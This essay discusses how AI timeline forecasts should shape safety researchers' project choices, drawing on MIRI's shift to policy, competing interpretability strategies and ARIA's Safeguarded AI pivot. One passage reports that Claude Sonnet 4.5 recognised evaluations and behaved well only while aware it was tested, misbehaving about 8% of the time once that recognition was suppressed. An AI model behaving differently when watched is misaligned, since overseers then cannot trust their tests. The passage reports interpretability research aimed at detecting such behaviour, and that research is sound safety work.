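Tests of how well AI can do research on its own are evidence about which work to leave to it. Kirgis and colleagues had AI agents write two papers, which expert reviewers rejected, and they plan to repeat the study with newer models. If reviewers accepted the new papers, our researcher would have good reason to run fewer routine experiments and spend more time checking AI output, even if her timeline had not changed.

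A new law changes the purpose of demonstrations and training. Before Illinois passed SB 315, evidence of dangerous behaviour could help persuade its legislators. Now that companies there will need independent audits from January 2028, auditors will need reliable tests and people who can run them. Auditors are probably scarce, as the California committee expected, and someone who starts training in January 2027 might be able to help with the first Illinois audits.

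A pause matters if it is long and other developers cannot use it to catch up. OpenAI's two-week pause should not have changed anyone's choice of project. Even if it delayed the cut-off by two weeks, it made every project only slightly more likely to finish in time and did not change their ranking. A binding slowdown of several years would favour theory and doctorates, but anyone relying on one should consider what they would do if it ended early.

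### What switching costs

Someone partway through a slow project should count only the time it still needs when comparing it with an alternative. Suppose our researcher is two years into her eight-year theory when her median falls to three years. On that forecast, starting the theory would make sense only if it were worth at least 5.7 times as much as the training method. With six years left, finishing it requires a ratio of only 3.6, or 3.2 if she would need six months to find a good new project. So a theory worth four times as much as the method would be worth finishing but not worth starting.

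She would also keep and lose different things depending on which project she left.

| Project | What she keeps | What she may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Training method | Engineering skill, test data, code | Access to a company's models, if she leaves the company |
| Demonstration | Scenarios she can rerun on new models | Contacts among the officials she meant to persuade |
| Mentoring | Experience of supervising | Her trainee's progress, if nobody else takes him on |
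| Theory | Finished results that other researchers can use | Most of the value of any unfinished step |

The training method is probably the easiest to abandon. If a mentor stops, much of the harm falls on the trainee, which is a reason to prefer a ten-week fellowship to an open-ended commitment when the forecast is unstable.

### Work that holds up under any timeline

Elmore (2025) argues in *Enough about AI timelines* that if every small update to timeline forecasts matters to a project, it is probably too fragile to be worth doing. Holly Elmore leads PauseAI US, which protests and lobbies for an indefinite pause in frontier AI development until it is safe to proceed. She thinks this demand makes sense whether progress is fast or slow, because it does not depend on exactly how capable the models have become.

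Elmore saw people give up projects that might not peak until 2029 and spend months looking for faster ones, which were usually worse. She thinks they wrongly assumed that a project counts only if it ends before the median date. In a hypothetical example, a campaign achieves 1 unit of influence in its first year, 2 in its second, 3 in its third and 4 in its fourth. Its organiser could instead spend six months finding a quicker project that achieves 2 units a year. Both options achieve a total of 1 unit after one year and 3 after two, but after four years the campaign is ahead by 10 to 7, so its organiser has no reason to leave.

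The result depends on how good the alternative is. A replacement that achieved 3 units a year would be ahead at the end of each of the first four years. Elmore doubts that people often find such good replacements, because they would already be working on them. But a project that is second best on a long timeline can become the best on a short one, so after a large change in the forecast, someone might find a better project that they had reasonably passed over.

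Levin, who later made the calculation about a master's degree, replied under the post. He agreed that people plan too much around a median year, but he disagreed that they already know what they need to know. He gave several examples of choices that depend on when people will make the most important decisions about AI:

- Everyone's political strategy, including PauseAI's, depends on whether the current US administration will make them.
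- Public statements are worth less, compared with research or training, if the decision-makers will have forgotten them.
- A student has to know whether she can afford to be away for a few years.
- Funders have to know when to spend.
- The value of technical safety research depends on how closely the most transformative models will resemble today's.

Another commenter gave a case where a mistake would be hard to undo. Someone who wants to specialise in influencing one American party should lean towards the Republicans if she expects transformative AI before January 2029. On longer timelines, the Democrats have about an even chance of holding the presidency when transformative AI arrives. Contacts in a party probably take years to build, so she can't easily switch parties if her forecast changes.

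The success of a pause campaign may also depend on timing. One reader raised Carl Shulman's worry that pushing for a pause too early might spoil the chance of getting one when AI is improving fastest. Elmore answered that people need time to get used to the idea, and that a frightening incident will help mainly if they have already heard that a pause could prevent such incidents. She also expects the campaign to gain influence by using the influence it has. A commenter supported her by quoting the AI researcher Evan Hubinger's argument that presidents gain influence by getting their bills through Congress. That argument favours campaigning early if the campaign wins something, but offers less support if it loses.

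A project can also have similar value under every timeline because it would achieve little in any of them. Dickens, who built the spending model discussed earlier, thinks slowing AI is the plan that works in the most scenarios, but admits that an international treaty would be hard to achieve. A pause campaign is a good choice only if its chance of success is large enough, and forecasts of AI capabilities are not enough to establish that.

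Todd's position seems more useful for most people. He advised against changing plans from month to month, but thought forecasts had shortened enough between 2022 and 2024 for many people to reconsider. In his view, general movement-building had become less attractive than direct work on AI. He still wanted many people to build skills and organisations that would pay off in the 2030s, because these might give them about ten times as much leverage. If so, and if the effects are otherwise comparable, the slower path is better than immediate work when it has more than a one-in-ten chance of paying off in time.

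### MIRI gives policy priority over research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has changed course several times. It began in 2000 by trying to speed up AI, on the assumption that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky decided this was wrong, and MIRI turned to alignment in about 2003. It later worked on building communities, then on agent foundations from 2013, and then on a more engineering-heavy programme from 2017. In December 2020, Nate Soares wrote that the 2017 programme had largely failed.

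In 2023 MIRI made policy and public communication its priorities. Its main aim became an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. It continued some technical research, but had become more pessimistic that the research would succeed in time unless policy gave researchers longer to do it.

MIRI changed course because it had lost hope in technical solutions and had found the public more receptive than it expected. In March 2023, an article by Yudkowsky was the most visited page on TIME magazine's website for a week. Later that year, Senate leader Chuck Schumer opened a forum on AI by asking attendees how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was. The timeline alone does not explain the decision. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, their median estimate was nine years until AGI and the mean was 14.6. Nine years is almost twice as long as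 RLHF took to go from its 2017 paper to OpenAI's default model.

MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for better plans, so about three years passed between Soares's admission and the public account of the new strategy. In reply to a forum post by Roko (2024), a member of MIRI's communications staff said that 2024 had looked quieter from outside in large part because MIRI was making the shift. By then it had new communications and technical governance teams. Its end-of-year update, MIRI (2024), reported enough reserves for about two years, with uncertain funding after that.

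One person at MIRI disagreed with the choice, arguing in a footnote to the strategy update that research was still MIRI's greatest strength in the medium to long term. This person wanted more experiments and technical arguments aimed at regulators and AI companies, and expected influencing companies to achieve more than regulation over the next one to three years. A reader of the update feared that MIRI would gain little political influence and would only discourage people from doing technical research.

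MIRI called its policy efforts very unlikely to succeed, but thought every other plan was even less likely to work. Senior people in AI have since called for a slowdown, including Amodei in September 2026, but it is hard to tell how much MIRI contributed.

### Three responses in interpretability

Researchers disagreed in 2025 about work to understand models' inner workings, even though many of them thought advanced AI could be close. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei said that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. He expected that within five to ten years there would be a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced models, which he compared to an MRI scan. On those dates, the scan could arrive three to nine years after the AI it was meant to examine.

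Someone using the cut-off rule would probably have dropped this work, but Amodei said Anthropic was "doubling down" on it. He thought it could still help because even partial progress makes some problems easier to find. He also thought export controls on chips could give democratic countries a lead of one or two years, part of which they could spend finishing the work before building the most powerful systems. That lead would not cover a three-year gap, so interpretability would also have to speed up. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027.

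Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, explained why its team had moved from trying to reverse-engineer neural networks almost completely to working on more immediate problems. The team now judges a method by whether it succeeds at a task that stands in for one that will matter with future AI. It wants its work to be useful within about ten years and gives extra weight to the possibility that AGI arrives in two to five years.

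Google DeepMind cut back its research on sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many separate concepts that people may be able to recognise. It had spent much of 2024 on them, largely trying to make them reproduce the model's activity more accurately. The team later decided that it had learned little from this measure. It learned more from tests on real tasks. For example, it had predicted that classifiers built on sparse autoencoders would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. The autoencoders remained useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, but not useful enough to justify so much of the field's effort.

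The team's main example of the new approach came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misalignment on Anthropic's existing tests, because it often recognised that it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers found a pattern in the model's internal activity linked to this recognition and subtracted it, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. They derived the pattern from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. Interpretability therefore helped with a safety test well before anyone could fully explain a model's internal activity, which supports both Amodei's claim that partial results matter and Google DeepMind's claim that simple methods can provide them.

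Google DeepMind also set a rule for when to drop a research direction. Its researchers aim to find out within two weeks whether a direction is promising, and recommend extending an exploration at most once before requiring a test. The team lost less by switching than MIRI did, because its skills in working with model internals carried over to the new problems.

One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected to the change, arguing that looking for a predictable payoff within ten years steers people away from the most important discoveries. His example was Newton, who could not have foreseen the uses of mechanics. He also complained that much of the field had stopped trying to solve alignment, though he thought this team's approach was more principled than most. Someone replied that most progress comes from small steps, and that many people reasonably believe such steps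 can greatly reduce the risk from AI.

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a personal essay by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, defended the original aim. It argued that AGI will probably look very different from current models, so researchers who know why a safety method works have a better chance of foreseeing when it will fail. The essay also disputed the idea that ambitious work gives poor feedback. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behaviour using more than two dozen of a model's attention heads (components that move information between words), each with 64 channels. OpenAI's newer method explained behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. This is a large improvement, but the comparison isn't quite fair because OpenAI trained new models designed to be easier to understand.

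Timelines mattered more in the comments. One supporter thought ambitious work could still succeed in time because advanced AI may be more than a few years away and AI may automate much of the research. He wanted the field to judge a project by where it could lead after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of AI labour. A sceptic replied that no one could ever hold every detail of a large model in mind, but still wanted the field to include some ambitious work because it was more likely to apply to very different systems. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, one of the field's founders, told Wiblin that the most ambitious version of the idea was probably dead.

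### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder, changed course explicitly because of the pace of AI progress. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme set out in 2024 to show that AI could do useful work under mathematical safety guarantees. ARIA hoped to build agreement that companies should deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper", a system that checks the AI's output against such guarantees.

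Part of the plan was to fund a team to develop specialised AI for this work. ARIA's *TA2 Phase 2 Programme Solicitation Call* (2025) offered a single £18 million grant, with applications due on 1 October. ARIA had already paid a handful of teams to prepare full proposals, but it stopped the selection after they had spent months preparing.

In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the programme's director, David Dalrymple, wrote that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and that METR's measurements were consistent with this. He was responding to a trend over four or five models rather than a single surprise. He now expected ordinary models to gain many of the capabilities the new team was supposed to develop, so the team was worth much less. When he mentioned that he would probably choose none of the applicants, a colleague asked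 why they didn't stop immediately. The agency's chief executive agreed to stop on a call soon afterwards.

In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann says that ARIA moved the £18 million to tools for writing and checking mathematical proofs about software and other systems, including theory that the plan describes as a long-horizon bet. ARIA expects large numbers of AI agents to produce the proofs, so faster AI progress made the tools more valuable. Short timelines moved money towards theory in this case, contrary to the common view, because the theory is meant to make AI labour trustworthy.

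ARIA also cancelled a planned second round of projects on uses such as energy and supply chains, and shifted towards cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page, existing projects on those uses would run to their scheduled end, which limited the disruption to people already doing the work. One of Dalrymple's ideas for the new direction was a firewall with a mathematical proof that its software is secure.

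A second reason for the changes was political. Ammann wrote that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would focus on making society more resilient. The programme ends in late 2027, so it is too early to know whether the new tools will work. The tools might also speed up AI development, because ARIA plans to let AI companies use them to train models in formal reasoning.

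### Which beliefs explain the different choices

| Organisation | Stated timeline | What it cut | What it expanded | Belief behind the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, 2023 | Staff median of nine years | Technical research | Policy and public communication | Alignment is too hard to solve in time, but governments might act |
| Anthropic, April 2025, according to Amodei | Powerful AI as soon as 2026 or 2027 | Nothing stated | Interpretability | A breakthrough is near, and nobody can stop AI progress |
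| Google DeepMind's interpretability team, 2025 | Extra weight on two to five years | Complete reverse-engineering, sparse autoencoders | Tests and tools for current models | Partial understanding is enough to reduce the risk |
| ARIA, 2025 | Faster than it expected in 2024 | Specialised AI development | Tools for mathematical proof, cybersecurity | Companies will build the specialised AI anyway |

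All four thought very capable AI might arrive within a few years, but they made different choices. MIRI's staff had the longest timeline in the table and made the biggest break with technical research.

The outside essay *MIRI's communications strategy, with the public and with us* argues that MIRI's view of the risk depends on whether a machine's goals will match ours closely enough by the time it can outsmart us, not on whether that takes a day or a hundred years. MIRI's leaders think a good match is very unlikely, partly because they doubt that competing, error-prone organisations could solve even a fairly easy alignment problem. If they are right, methods that make each new model a little safer will not be enough. Google DeepMind's team chose such methods because it thinks partial progress can make a real difference.

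Beliefs about alignment explain only part of these choices. A commenter on *MIRI's communications strategy, with the public and with us* pointed out that someone can think the risk is very high and still expect government involvement to make it worse. MIRI's choice requires some hope that governments will help. In his 2025 essay, Amodei called the technology's progress inexorable and hoped only to steer it, though he has since called for a slowdown. ARIA's decision depended more on what companies would do without its money than on how hard alignment is.

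Our researcher can test how much the timeline mattered by asking what each organisation would have done if it had expected AI in twenty years. Google DeepMind says it would still prefer work with quick feedback. MIRI might have kept more of its research, but its 2017 programme would still have failed. ARIA would probably have awarded the £18 million grant, because ordinary models would not have caught up so soon. So if she shortens her own timeline, ARIA's reasoning applies to her most directly, provided she can name the part of her work that AI companies are about to do anyway. To follow MIRI or Google DeepMind, she would first have to decide how hard she thinks alignment is.
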